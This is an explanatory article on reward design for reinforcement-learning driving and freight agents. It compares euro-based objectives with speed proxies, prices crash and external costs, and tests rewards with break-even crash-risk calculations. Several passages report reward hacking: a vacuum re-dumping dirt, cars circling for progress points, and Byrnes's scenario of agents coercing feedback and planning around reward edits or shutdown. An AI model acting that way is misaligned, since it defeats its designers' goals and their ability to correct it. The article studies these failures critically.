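# Realistic economic objectives and simplified proxy rewards in training driving and logistics agents

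## What a reward function does, and the two ways to choose one

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulated one at first, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Over many thousands of attempts, training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. Researchers have used the method to train agents that drive trucks and cars, switch traffic lights, reorder stock and assign drivers to deliveries. For each of these jobs, someone must first write the reward function, the rule that calculates the reward from what just happened. The agent then learns whatever behaviour scores well under that rule, whether or not the person who wrote it intended that behaviour.

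A designer can base the reward on actual income and costs, such as the fee for a delivered load, the driver's wage and the electricity bill. Alternatively, the designer can base it on something easier to measure and quicker to learn from, such as speed or the length of a queue.

### One truck trip

In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024) trained an agent to drive a heavy truck along 2,200 metres of simulated highway among 15 cars. About once a second, the agent observes the truck's speed and lane, the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the position and speed of every vehicle within 200 metres, then picks one of eight actions. It can set the gap to the vehicle ahead at one, two or three seconds, raise or lower the desired speed by 1 metre per second, move one lane left or right, or change nothing. Conventional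 control software calculates the acceleration and carries out the lane changes. The trip ends when the truck arrives, crashes or leaves the road, or after 500 decisions.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the policy is a neural network, which at first chooses more or less at random. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the training algorithm used in much of the research on driving and logistics, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a widely used traffic simulator, provides the road and controls the other cars.

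Pathare and colleagues wrote two main reward functions for this trip. The first is in euros and subtracts energy, driver and accident costs from the revenue for arriving. The second has no monetary terms and gives, at each step, the truck's speed divided by its maximum speed of 25 metres per second, so driving at 20 gives 0.8. It subtracts 1 for a lane change and 10 for a collision, a near-collision or leaving the road. On arrival it adds 100 divided by the trip time.

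The sum of the rewards over one trip is the return. A truck that holds 22 metres per second and never changes lane earns 0.88 per second for 100 seconds, then collects a bonus of 1 on arrival, for a return of 89. A truck that drives at 11 metres per second earns half as much per second for twice as long, and its return is 88.5. The speed term always adds up to the distance divided by 25, however fast the truck goes, so the plain sum gives almost no incentive to drive faster.

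The reason to hurry comes from the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which rewards shrink for each step of delay. Pathare and colleagues set it at 0.99. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is the discount factor, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward 100 steps away now counts for about 37% of its full value. The fast trip is worth about 56 and the slow one about 38, and an agent can learn from that difference. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a critical review of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving, notes that the plain sum is generally considered the correct measure for tasks with a natural end, such as a drive. Researchers discount mainly because it helps the algorithm to learn. In the truck's speed-based reward, discounting creates nearly all of the incentive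 to drive fast, which someone who saw speed in the formula would probably not guess.

The speed-based reward produced a competent driver. An agent trained on it with PPO reached the target in 97.8% of test trips and crashed or left the road in 1.6%.

Agents drive differently when their reward functions prioritize different costs. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), a study of simulated truck trips of about 3 kilometres, policies that prioritized a low energy cost tended to drive slowly, which raised the cost of the driver's time. Policies that prioritized a low driver cost drove faster and used more energy, and both styles were reasonable responses to the costs in the reward.

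### Economic objectives, proxies and shaping

An economic objective is a reward calculated from the job's actual revenues and costs, in a currency. For the truck, the reward is the payment for the delivered load minus the cost of energy, the driver's hours and any accident. For a warehouse that decides each week how much to reorder, it is sales revenue minus the cost of buying and storing the goods.

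A proxy reward stands in for the real goal because it is easier to measure or to learn from. Speed is a proxy for a truck trip's profit. In the warehouse, a common proxy is the share of weeks in which stock does not run out. This share is worth tracking, but an agent rewarded for nothing else can raise it to 100% by buying far too much stock.

A shaping reward is extra reward for behaviour that the designer thinks will lead to the goal, added to speed up learning. The agent receives the sum of the true reward and the shaping reward and cannot tell them apart. In the driving papers they reviewed, Knox and colleagues found rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. The designer of a warehouse agent might add a small bonus whenever stock is near the level that experienced planners like to hold.

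Knox and colleagues observe that nobody can clearly separate true reward from shaping until someone has written down the true reward, and nobody has done so definitively for driving. In the truck study, for example, Pathare and colleagues kept a penalty of 0.1 for each lane change in the first version of their euro-based reward, although changing lanes incurs no actual charge. They dropped the penalty from a later version so that only actual costs and revenues remained.

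### Pay for outcomes, not for means

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, tell designers to base the measure of performance on "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than on how they think the agent should behave. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. Its best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. A better measure gives a point for each clean square at each moment, perhaps with a deduction for electricity and noise. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the same advice in nearly the same words in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, as Knox and colleagues point out. They add that a designer who knows something about good behaviour should build it into the agent's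 starting policy or its starting estimates of future reward, rather than into the reward.

Practitioners often break this rule. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed used shaping, and that two more arguably did. Shaping can encourage the wrong behaviour in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from another driver who is behaving erratically.

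Designers use proxy rewards because real outcomes come late and rarely. Much of the value of a drive depends on whether the vehicle arrives, and by then the agent has made anywhere from a hundred to several thousand decisions, so it is hard to tell which ones deserve credit. The problem is worse for an untrained agent, which may go a very long time without arriving once and can't learn from a reward it never receives. In stock control, an order placed today may not lead to a sale, or to unsold goods, for weeks. A small reward at every step gives the agent feedback in the meantime.

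Shaping often makes learning visibly faster, but Knox and colleagues warn that it can also lower the best performance the agent could ever reach, without the designer noticing. Some shaping methods are mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 publications in detail, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

Still, the textbook rule is too strict as a ban, because an agent with limited learning time and information may get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. For example, animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved a liking for certain tastes, which worked well enough until sugar became cheap.

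The sugar problem is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes writes that "Goodhart's law" and "reward hacking" (scoring high on the reward while doing badly on the goal behind it) are nearly synonyms.

Knox and colleagues argue that an economic objective should escape Goodhart's law, at least in part. Suppose a reward counts both fuel and collisions, and both matter. Saving fuel could in principle discourage a burst of acceleration that would avoid a crash, but if the weights are right, the crash costs so much more than the fuel that the agent will accelerate. Trading one real outcome against another at the right weights improves the overall result. If the reward also gives points for lane-centring, the agent can sacrifice a real outcome for those points, raising its score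 while making the overall result worse. The argument depends almost entirely on the weights being right and on the reward including every important outcome.

### Money is a stand-in too

A haulage firm's accounts record what the firm pays and receives, so a reward based on them usually leaves out what people on and near the road want, such as getting home unhurt and sleeping through the night on a street that trucks use. Russell and Norvig's list of aims for an automated taxi includes profit alongside safety, legality, comfort and minimal disturbance to other drivers. Knox and colleagues also count pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and the climate among those with a stake in how a vehicle drives. The firm pays for some of the harms from driving through fines, claims or lost customers. The reward function leaves out the rest, which are unpriced costs borne by others.

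So a reward in money is also a proxy, and the two approaches differ in how close the reward is to what people want from a truck. Lane position is far from it, speed is somewhat closer, and profit per delivered load is closer still. A designer can go further and put a price on harms the firm isn't billed for, since a reward in money doesn't have to count only the firm's costs.

Pathare and colleagues write that realistic rewards "can lead to policies that are more aligned with human expectations". This is a reasonable hope, and it explains much of the appeal of economic objectives. Their experiments measured arrivals, crashes, speed and cost, but not what people expected of the truck, so they do not test the claim directly.

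### The wider argument over measured rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI agents in general should learn from "grounded" rewards, which arise from the environment itself. They contrast these with human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that an agent trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate, as an agent trained on results can. Their list of possible signals includes cost, profit, sales and energy consumption, but also speed, distance and likes, so a grounded reward may be an economic objective or a crude proxy. They propose that a neural network select and combine signals to suit the user's request, and adjust the combination over time based on the user's reported satisfaction. They count this as a safety benefit, because people could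 correct a bad reward step by step as they noticed its effects, but they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Byrnes replied within weeks, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), that the plan fails for agents as capable as the ones Silver and Sutton predict. If the reward for improving someone's fitness counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can score higher by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts a Spanish exam result, the agent can bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback gives the agent a reason to extract good feedback, by force if necessary, and a clever system for choosing among reward functions doesn't help if every available function leads to bad behaviour. Byrnes grants that training the agent, watching what it does, switching it off and editing the reward, the usual remedy, is "a great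 approach for today". He expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the edit and plan around it, and he says that nobody, including him, yet has a reward function that solves the problem. The highway agent has only eight actions and cannot bribe anyone. The remedy is still available for agents like it, provided that somebody notices the bad behaviour and traces it to the reward.

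## Listing the outcomes that matter and pricing them

To write an economic objective, a designer lists the outcomes the agent can change and prices each one. Pathare and colleagues published every price in their euro-based truck reward, so anyone can check how they arrived at it. They started from the truck's total cost of operation, which includes energy, the driver, wear and insurance, but they left wear and insurance premiums out of the reward.

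### The truck reward, term by term

In the later version, without the penalty for changing lanes, the reward in euros for each step is

r = −0.5E − 0.0139t − 1,000H + 2.78D

E is the electricity the truck uses during the step, in kilowatt-hours, and t is the length of the step in seconds. H equals 1 if the truck collides, nearly collides or leaves the road, and D equals 1 if it reaches its target. Each is 0 otherwise.

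Electricity costs 0.5 euros per kilowatt-hour, and the amount used depends on the force needed to accelerate a 40-tonne truck and overcome air drag and the rolling resistance of its tyres. At a steady 22 metres per second on a flat road, air drag is about 1,070 newtons and rolling resistance about 1,960. Moving the truck 2,200 metres against both takes 1.85 kilowatt-hours and costs 0.925 euros. Accelerating it from a standstill to 22 metres per second takes more, about 2.7 kilowatt-hours, or 1.34 euros. The formula credits all of that energy back when the truck brakes, as if regenerative braking had no losses. A real electric truck recovers only part of it, so the reward understates the cost of stop-start driving.

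The driver costs 50 euros an hour, or 1.39 cents a second. At 22 metres per second the trip takes 100 seconds, so the driver adds 1.39 euros and the total cost is 2.315 euros. With this reward, a slow trip costs more even without discounting.

The revenue is the cost of this ideal trip plus 20%, which gives 2.78 euros. Both the cost and the 20% markup are optimistic. When Pathare and colleagues let SUMO's built-in driving model control the truck in the same traffic, the trip cost 3.85 euros, so each delivery would have lost more than a euro. The markup is also far above what hauliers currently earn. The annual carrier survey by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the US trucking industry's research organisation, found operating margins below 1% for general truckload and refrigerated carriers in 2025, 4% for tank carriers and a small loss for flatbed carriers (ATRI, 2026).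 The profit on a trip is what the agent gains by driving rather than not driving, so it affects how much crash risk the reward makes worthwhile.

The 1,000 euros for a hazard is what insurers call the own-risk payment, the part of a claim that the vehicle's owner pays. Pathare and colleagues charge the same amount for a near-collision, which nobody would be billed for, so that charge is a shaping reward even though it is in euros. Their 2026 follow-up, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, keeps the 1,000 euros only for actual collisions.

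### The cheapest speed

Driving faster saves wages but uses more electricity, so one speed makes the trip cheapest. Let w be the driver's cost per second, p the price of a joule of energy, ρ the density of air, C the drag coefficient (a measure of how much the truck's shape resists the air), A the truck's frontal area and R the rolling resistance. At a constant speed v, each metre costs

c = w/v + p(½ρCAv² + R)

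The first term falls with speed because the driver spends less time on each metre. The second rises because drag grows with the square of speed. The cost is lowest where a slight increase in speed saves exactly as much in wages as it adds in electricity. Setting the derivative to zero gives w/v² = pρCAv, and therefore

v³ = w / (pρCA)

Rolling resistance does not affect which speed is best, because the truck must overcome the same resistance on every metre at any speed. The truck's mass therefore does not affect the choice either, and nor does the revenue, provided the truck arrives.

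At 50 euros an hour and 0.5 euros per kilowatt-hour, w/p is 100,000 watts. The follow-up study uses a drag coefficient of 0.6, a frontal area of 10 square metres and an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. The cheapest speed is then 24.04 metres per second, or about 87 kilometres per hour, and a 3,000-metre trip costs 3.68 euros. The original study uses a drag coefficient of 0.36 and an air density of 1.225, which give about 28.3 metres per second, or 102 kilometres per hour. Both simulators cap the truck at 25 metres per second, so with the original numbers the cheapest speed it can drive is the cap. The two studies use the same energy and labour prices, and nearly all of the difference in cheapest speed comes from the drag coefficient.

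Small errors in these prices do little harm. With the original numbers, the 2,200-metre trip costs 2.32 euros at 22 metres per second, 2.24 at 25 and 2.22 at 28.3. The cheapest speed varies with the cube root of the driver's wage, so doubling the wage raises that speed by only 26%.

Leaving a price out is much worse. The truck in these studies drives itself, yet the reward still charges for a driver. If an operator with no driver to pay removed that charge, w would be zero, and so would the cheapest speed. Apart from discounting and the trip's time limit, nothing in the reward would favour going faster than a crawl. Something similar happened in the 2026 follow-up, where the agent can weight energy, time and safety differently. On an empty road, two of the policies that favoured low energy use averaged less than 2 metres per second. They used at most 0.20 euros of electricity and ran out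 of time before covering 400 of the 3,000 metres.

Delay still costs money when a truck has no driver, and the designer has to price it. One cost is the use of the truck itself, which can't carry another load until it has delivered this one. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) reports that carriers that combine several customers' freight in one truck spent $13.39 an hour on buying or leasing trucks and $7.33 on trailers. At a round 20 euros an hour for the vehicle alone, the follow-up's numbers give a cheapest speed of 17.7 metres per second. At 70 euros an hour for the vehicle and driver, the cheapest speed is 26.9, which is above the cap. These purchase costs are only a rough guide to what an hour of a truck's time is worth. ATRI reports that carriers on average had no driver for about 10% of their trucks in 2025. An extra hour is worth little if the truck would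 otherwise stand in the yard, but in a busy week it may be worth a whole extra load.

The other reason is the cargo. The 2.78 euros is the same whether the truck arrives after 90 seconds or after 490, so there is no penalty for losing the customer's goodwill by being late. A price could come from a contract penalty for late delivery, for example. Governments also publish values for lost time. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* exists partly so that officials can weigh the delays some safety rules cause against the accidents they prevent.

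### What the accounts contain

ATRI's survey gives a fuller list of what a US haulier pays. The figures below come from the survey and FleetOwner's summary of it, *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports*.

| Cost | Dollars per mile, 2025 | In the truck reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver wages and benefits | 1.028 | Yes |
| Fuel | 0.482 | Yes, as electricity |
| Trucks and trailers | 0.404 | No |
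| Repair and maintenance | 0.215 | No |
| Insurance premiums | 0.106 | No |
| Tyres | 0.050 | No |
| Tolls | 0.043 | No |
| Permits and licences | 0.008 | No |
| Total | 2.336 | |

The driver and fuel account for about 65% of the total, so the truck reward omits about 35%. A missing cost misleads an agent only if the agent's choices change that cost. The highway agent picks speeds, gaps and lanes, which don't affect tolls or permits, so leaving those out is harmless. Hard braking wears out tyres and brakes faster, so a designer should include that wear if the simulator can estimate it. An agent that decides which loads to accept needs a reward that includes every cost in the table, since a load that covers only the driver and fuel loses money.

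The same reasoning applies to how the designer charges for a cost. An insurance premium of 10.6 cents per mile is a real expense, but charging it at a flat rate gives the agent no reason to drive carefully. To encourage careful driving, the designer has to apply the charge when a crash happens or increase it when the risk of one rises.

### Whose crash costs count

The 1,000-euro hazard charge is realistic in the narrow sense that it is roughly what the owner pays at the time of a claim. It understates even the haulier's own costs. According to ATRI, US fleets with more than 1,000 trucks paid 7.6 cents per mile in premiums in 2025, 5.4 cents in deductibles and self-insured losses, and 3.6 cents in litigation expenses. At the industry average of about 86,000 miles a year, that is roughly $14,000 per truck. Insurers also bear some of the loss, since US commercial vehicle insurance has been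 unprofitable in nine of the last ten years.

The harm to the people in the other vehicle is far greater. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US regulator for trucks and buses, publishes average crash costs for judging new safety rules. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) puts the average cost of a large-truck crash at $49,398 if nobody is hurt, $326,810 if someone is injured and $15,230,414 if someone dies, all in 2023 dollars. If we treat dollars and euros as equal, these costs are about 50, 330 and 15,000 times the charge in the truck reward.

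FMCSA starts from police reports, sorts crashes and casualties by severity, and adds up medical care, lost productivity, legal and emergency services, property damage and the delay to other traffic. It then adds an amount for suffering and loss of life, based on the value of a statistical life. This value comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million as the current US figure, for 2025. FMCSA prices injuries as fractions of a statistical life, from 0.003 for a minor injury to 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical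 one. A fatal crash costs more than one statistical life ($13.2 million in 2023) partly because one crash can kill or injure several people.

If a simulator records only whether the truck crashed, the designer has to set a single price by averaging over crashes of different severity. Suppose that out of 1,000 crashes, 10 were fatal, 200 caused injuries and 790 harmed no one. With FMCSA's figures, the average crash would cost about $257,000, and the fatal crashes would account for nearly 60% of the total cost. The right price therefore depends heavily on how often crashes are fatal, which varies with speed and with what the truck hits. A designer could do better by making the charge depend on the speed of the impact and on who was hit.

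### Costs the haulier never sees

Crashes are one example of a broader gap between private cost, which the operator pays, and social cost, which also includes what everyone else bears. In *Transportsektorns samhällsekonomiska kostnader för 2025*, the annual report on the social costs of transport from the Swedish transport analysis agency Trafikanalys, Ljungberg and Brandt (2026) classify a cost as internal if people generally have reason to consider it, as they do with wear on their own vehicles. Exhaust fumes, noise and road damage are external, and so missing from the operator's accounts, unless a tax or charge makes the operator pay for them.

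The appendix volume, Trafikanalys' *Transportsektorns samhällsekonomiska kostnader 2025* (2026), gives these costs per kilometre for a 62-tonne diesel truck with a trailer.

| External cost | Rural, kronor per km | Urban, kronor per km |
|---|---|---|
| Road wear | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Accidents | 0.48 | 1.56 |
| Carbon dioxide | 3.06 | 3.42 |
| Other emissions | 0.01 | 1.84 |
| Noise | 0 | 1.72 |
| Total | 5.27 | 10.25 |

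Fuel tax brings in 1.67 kronor per kilometre on rural roads, which covers 32% of such a truck's external costs there, and 1.86 kronor in towns, which covers 18%. The rural noise cost is zero because Trafikanalys assumes that nobody lives close enough to hear the truck. The figures leave out congestion.

The simulated truck is electric and somewhat lighter. Even if it caused no emissions, road wear and accidents at these rates would cost nearly 5 kronor over 2,200 metres of rural road, a little under half a euro. The planned profit on the trip is 0.46 euros, so on these numbers the delivery roughly breaks even for society, while the haulier makes a healthy profit. An agent that only controls the truck's speed can do little about road wear, but one that decides whether to send the truck, or whether to route it through a town, would choose differently if its reward included these costs.

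### Profit summed over everyone

Knox and colleagues propose rewarding a driving agent by the change a drive causes in expected net profit across all stakeholders. They would value outcomes that have no market price by what people are willing to pay for them. Researchers had already used monetary rewards for stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a driving agent on one. They were surprised by how many outcomes of driving already had a usable price, and gave the value of a statistical life as their main example.

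One advantage of pricing every outcome in euros is that it removes the need for weights. A designer who adds up points for speed, comfort and safety has to decide how many points of comfort a point of safety is worth, and Knox and colleagues found that researchers usually do this by trial and error. Prices in euros determine these trade-offs instead, and other people can check the prices against evidence.

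Summing over everyone also changes what belongs in the reward. The 2.78 euros cancels because the haulier gains it and the customer pays it. The value of having the goods delivered remains, and is usually more than the customer paid. Taxes and insurance payouts also cancel. So does the driver's wage, which is income to the driver, but whatever else the driver could have done with the hour still counts as a cost. A designer who adds external costs to a haulier's accounts gets a mixture of private and social costs. That may be good enough, but it isn't the sum Knox and colleagues describe.

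A longer list makes it easier to count something twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a designer who penalises both collisions and repair costs. The repair bill after a collision then counts twice, although the collision penalty also covers harm to people and the repair penalty also covers everyday wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property and damage to the vehicle, then dropping the last part because the repair bill already includes it. Similarly, FMCSA's crash costs already include property damage and delay, so a designer who uses them should not charge for those again. Overlaps can also appear after the reward is written. Ljungberg and Brandt expect emissions trading to cover carbon dioxide from road transport from 2028, and a reward with its own carbon charge would count the same emissions twice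 once fuel prices included the carbon cost.

Omitted outcomes are harder to find because they don't appear in the reward. Knox and colleagues, quoting earlier work, write that leaving an outcome out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. If a reward counts progress but not the passengers' experience, the agent may learn to accelerate and brake violently. Knox and colleagues offer a starting list of eight outcomes to check against: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the vehicle. The truck reward covers at most four of them.

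### Objections to pricing a life

People who defend putting a price on a life, which many find offensive, usually reply that the figure values small changes in risk rather than any particular person. The Local's *Sweden’s traffic regulator increases 'value' of road safety* (2018) makes this point about the Swedish figure, which reflects how much Swedes would pay to reduce the risk of road accidents. A more practical reply is that every driving reward with a crash penalty already contains such a price, whether or not anyone worked it out. The speed-based truck reward deducts 10 points for a collision and gives 0.88 points for a second of driving at 22 metres per second. Apart from the lost remainder of the trip, a crash cancels out about 11 seconds of driving. In the euro version, a crash costs the same as 20 hours of the driver's pay, and stating the price in money at least makes it easy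 to see that it is too low.

The official figures also differ. Sweden raised its value of a statistical life from 24 million to 40.5 million kronor in 2018, or about 3.9 million euros, while the US figure for that year was $10.5 million. *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Gribbin, 2008) gives the 1993 US value as $2.5 million, and the value has grown more than fivefold since then. Ljungberg and Brandt admit that estimates of transport's external costs often change because methods change, and they trust comparisons between types of transport more than the absolute amounts. A designer can tolerate this uncertainty because the Swedish and US values differ by a factor of two or three, whereas the hazard charge in the truck reward is too low by a factor of about 50 even for a crash in which nobody is hurt.

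A more serious difficulty is that willingness to pay also depends on income. The US Department of Transportation raises its value of a statistical life as real incomes rise. If the method were applied person by person, it would make an agent more careful around the rich than around the poor. Governments avoid this by using one value for everybody, although they don't always agree that they should. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at double the adult figure. It returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had seen "no sound rationale" for the doubling. Even with a single value within each country, an agent driving a truck would have less incentive to be careful in countries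 where that value is lower.

Pricing risk also raises a problem of consent. What people would pay to lower their own risk doesn't settle whether a haulier may raise it, particularly for a cyclist who gets nothing out of the delivery. Summing outcomes over all stakeholders lets one person's profit offset another person's danger. Governments accept such trades when they build roads and set safety rules, but they answer to the people they expose to the risk, and the designer of a reward function generally doesn't. Better prices don't remove this objection, so a designer who takes it seriously would cap the risk to outsiders as well as price it.

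### Outcomes that resist a price

Knox and colleagues tried to write reward terms for three items on their list and ran into trouble with each. The simplest way to reward progress is by the share of the route that the vehicle has covered. On average, this gives the same score to a taxi that always stops exactly halfway and one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, although almost any passenger would prefer the second. The value of a partial trip depends on where it ends and why the passenger was travelling. Someone on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may want a snack. Unless the passenger tells the taxi that the trip is important, the reward can only use a rough estimate. The truck reward avoids this problem by giving no reward for anything short of arrival. That is harsh but easy to defend for freight, since a load that stops partway is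 rarely useful.

The penalties for breaking the law include fines, time spent with the police and the courts, and sometimes prison, and there is no obvious way to convert them all into money. Enforcement also uses public resources, and the rules differ from place to place. Even with a correct conversion, an agent that treats a fine as just another cost will break the law whenever doing so is worth more than the expected fine. With the original truck numbers, driving at 28.3 metres per second instead of 25 saves about 2 cents per trip, so without the cap the agent would speed unless the expected fine per trip were at least that large.

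Passengers' fear is difficult to measure. A passenger may be frightened when a car brakes late, even if the car stayed in control and there was no accident. Surveys after each ride would annoy passengers, and people report their feelings unreliably. Knox and colleagues suggest tracking whether passengers book again, which would also price their fear in lost revenue. This would miss frightened passengers who rebook because they have no other way to travel, as well as frightened drivers in nearby cars, who are not customers.

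Where no price seems right, a designer can forbid the behaviour instead. Pathare and colleagues cap the truck's speed at 25 metres per second. In the follow-up study, before the agent chooses its action, a filter removes any lane change that would leave too small a gap to the vehicles ahead or behind. With such rules, the designer doesn't have to put a price on danger, but the rules apply even in the rare case where breaking them would be safer, such as speeding up to get out of another vehicle's way.

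## Testing a reward on paper before training

A designer can find many wrong weights and missing outcomes in a reward before any training by imagining a few trips and calculating what each would score. Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight checks and applied them to the 19 driving publications they reviewed. They reconstructed the reward in detail for ten of the papers, mostly by writing to the researchers. The newest of the 19 publications date from 2020, so the results below describe the field's early years.

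| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how the vehicle drives rather than for results | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | Two trips that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Indifference point | The crash risk at which driving and parking score the same | None of 9 set a stricter limit than a drunk teenager's crash rate |
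| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in a trained agent that raise its score | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Results people care about that earn or cost nothing | No count |
| 6. Redundant outcomes | The same harm charged twice | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the full reward, discount factor, step length or end conditions | 9 of 10 |

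Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a flaw. Failing any of the last four is only a warning.

The loophole check needs a trained agent, but part of it is arithmetic. The designer takes a trip in which the agent shows a bad habit, writes out the same trip without the habit, and compares the two scores. If the trip with the habit scores higher, the reward has a loophole. A common example is a car that drives in circles to collect the reward for progress repeatedly. A subtler example from the driving papers is a simulated racing car that kept to the middle of the track, even where another line was faster, because it was rewarded for staying there.

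The eighth check matters because nobody can do the calculations without the missing details. For example, a reward of five points per step amounts to 50 points per second if a step lasts a tenth of a second, but only five if it lasts a full second.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

People can easily say which of two trips is better, but they struggle to score a trip consistently. The second check therefore uses a pair that everyone should rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked.

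A reward can easily rank a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a car that earns 1 point for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes scores 3 points, while a parked car scores 0.

Comparing a crash penalty with the reward for moving can show that the penalty is smaller than it looks. In a 2019 paper on urban driving by Jianyu Chen and colleagues, one of the seven that failed, the car loses 10 points for a crash. It can gain 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so it can make up the loss in about a fifth of a second.

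The speed-based proxy reward fails this check because it scores a truck that crashes above one that never moves. A truck that drives at 22 metres per second earns 44 points in the first half of the trip and loses 10 in the crash, so it finishes with 34, or about 29 with discounting. A truck that never moves gets 0. The euro-based economic objective ranks the two correctly, since the crash costs about 1,001 euros and standing still for the whole run costs 6.94 euros in driver pay.

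Still, the agent that Pathare and colleagues trained on the speed-based reward rarely crashed. A safe arrival is worth 89 points, far more than a crash halfway, so an agent that can drive safely has good reason to. The reward's wrong ranking of outcomes matters when the agent can't drive safely, for instance in thick fog or with a broken sensor, and should stay put.

### The crash risk at which driving breaks even

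A reward passes the second check if a crash scores even slightly less than parking. The third check measures the size of the gaps. Let S be the return for a successful trip, I the return for staying idle and C the return for crashing halfway. If the vehicle crashes with probability q, its average return from driving is (1 − q)S + qC. This equals I when

q = (S − I) / (S − C)

That crash risk is the indifference point, below which driving scores higher than parking. In another example from Knox's lecture, success earns 10 points, parking 0 and a crash −50. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but the indifference point q is 10/60, so driving still scores higher than parking when one trip in seven ends in a crash.

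To compare such a figure with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it into distance. At the indifference point the vehicle completes (1 − q)/q trips for every crash and covers half a route on the trip that ends in one. If the route has length L, the distance per crash is

d = L × ((1 − q)/q + ½)

The human figures come from police-reported crashes in the United States in 2014 and 2015. Drivers in their fifties had about one crash per 500,000 kilometres, and 16- and 17-year-olds had about one per 100,000. Being drunk multiplies the risk by roughly 37, which gives a drunk teenager about one crash per 3,000 kilometres. American law lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, so the highest crash rate society accepts presumably lies between one per 100,000 and one per 3,000 kilometres. These bounds are very rough, and the data are more than a decade old.

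Under the seven rewards that rank a crash above parking, parking is never the better choice, however high the crash risk. The other two have a limit on crash risk, but it is very high. A 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, on crossing junctions with a blocked view, gives 1 point for getting across and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. If a crossing takes five seconds and the run stops after 20, the break-even rate is about five clean crossings per crash. The runs with a blocked view last up to 60 seconds, so a car that waits loses 3 points instead of 1. This larger penalty makes more risk worthwhile, and two clean crossings per crash are enough.

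LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, had the strictest reward of the nine. The reward deducts more than 2,000 points for hitting a pedestrian at walking pace. But each drive is only about 40 metres long, so a few dozen crash-free drives, totalling a kilometre or two, make up for a crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still score higher under this reward by driving than by not driving.

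### The truck's break-even risk

Pathare and colleagues did not report this test for their truck, but their published prices are enough to run it. A clean trip earns 0.46 euros and an idle run costs 6.94, so a clean trip is worth 7.40 euros more than standing still. Dividing that difference by the cost of a crash gives a break-even risk of about 0.74% per trip, or one crash in roughly 300 kilometres, which is ten times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

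The 6.94 euros depends on the simulator's time limit, because the reward charges for a driver until the run stops after 500 one-second steps. A haulier doesn't have to pay a driver for a truck left in the depot. If parking is free, driving is worth only the 0.46 euros, and the limit on crash risk drops to about 0.046%, or one crash in roughly 4,700 kilometres. The truck would then have to crash slightly less often than the drunk teenager, though a sober teenager would still be over 20 times safer.

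The next table repeats the calculation with the US crash costs from the previous section, including the average cost for the example mix of 1,000 crashes.

| Price of a crash, euros | Break-even distance per crash if an idle run costs 6.94 euros | Break-even distance per crash if parking is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (owner's share of the claim) | 300 km | 4,700 km |
| 49,000 (average crash with nobody hurt) | 15,000 km | 230,000 km |
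| 257,000 (average over mixed crashes) | 76,000 km | 1.2 million km |
| 3.4 million | 1 million km | 16 million km |

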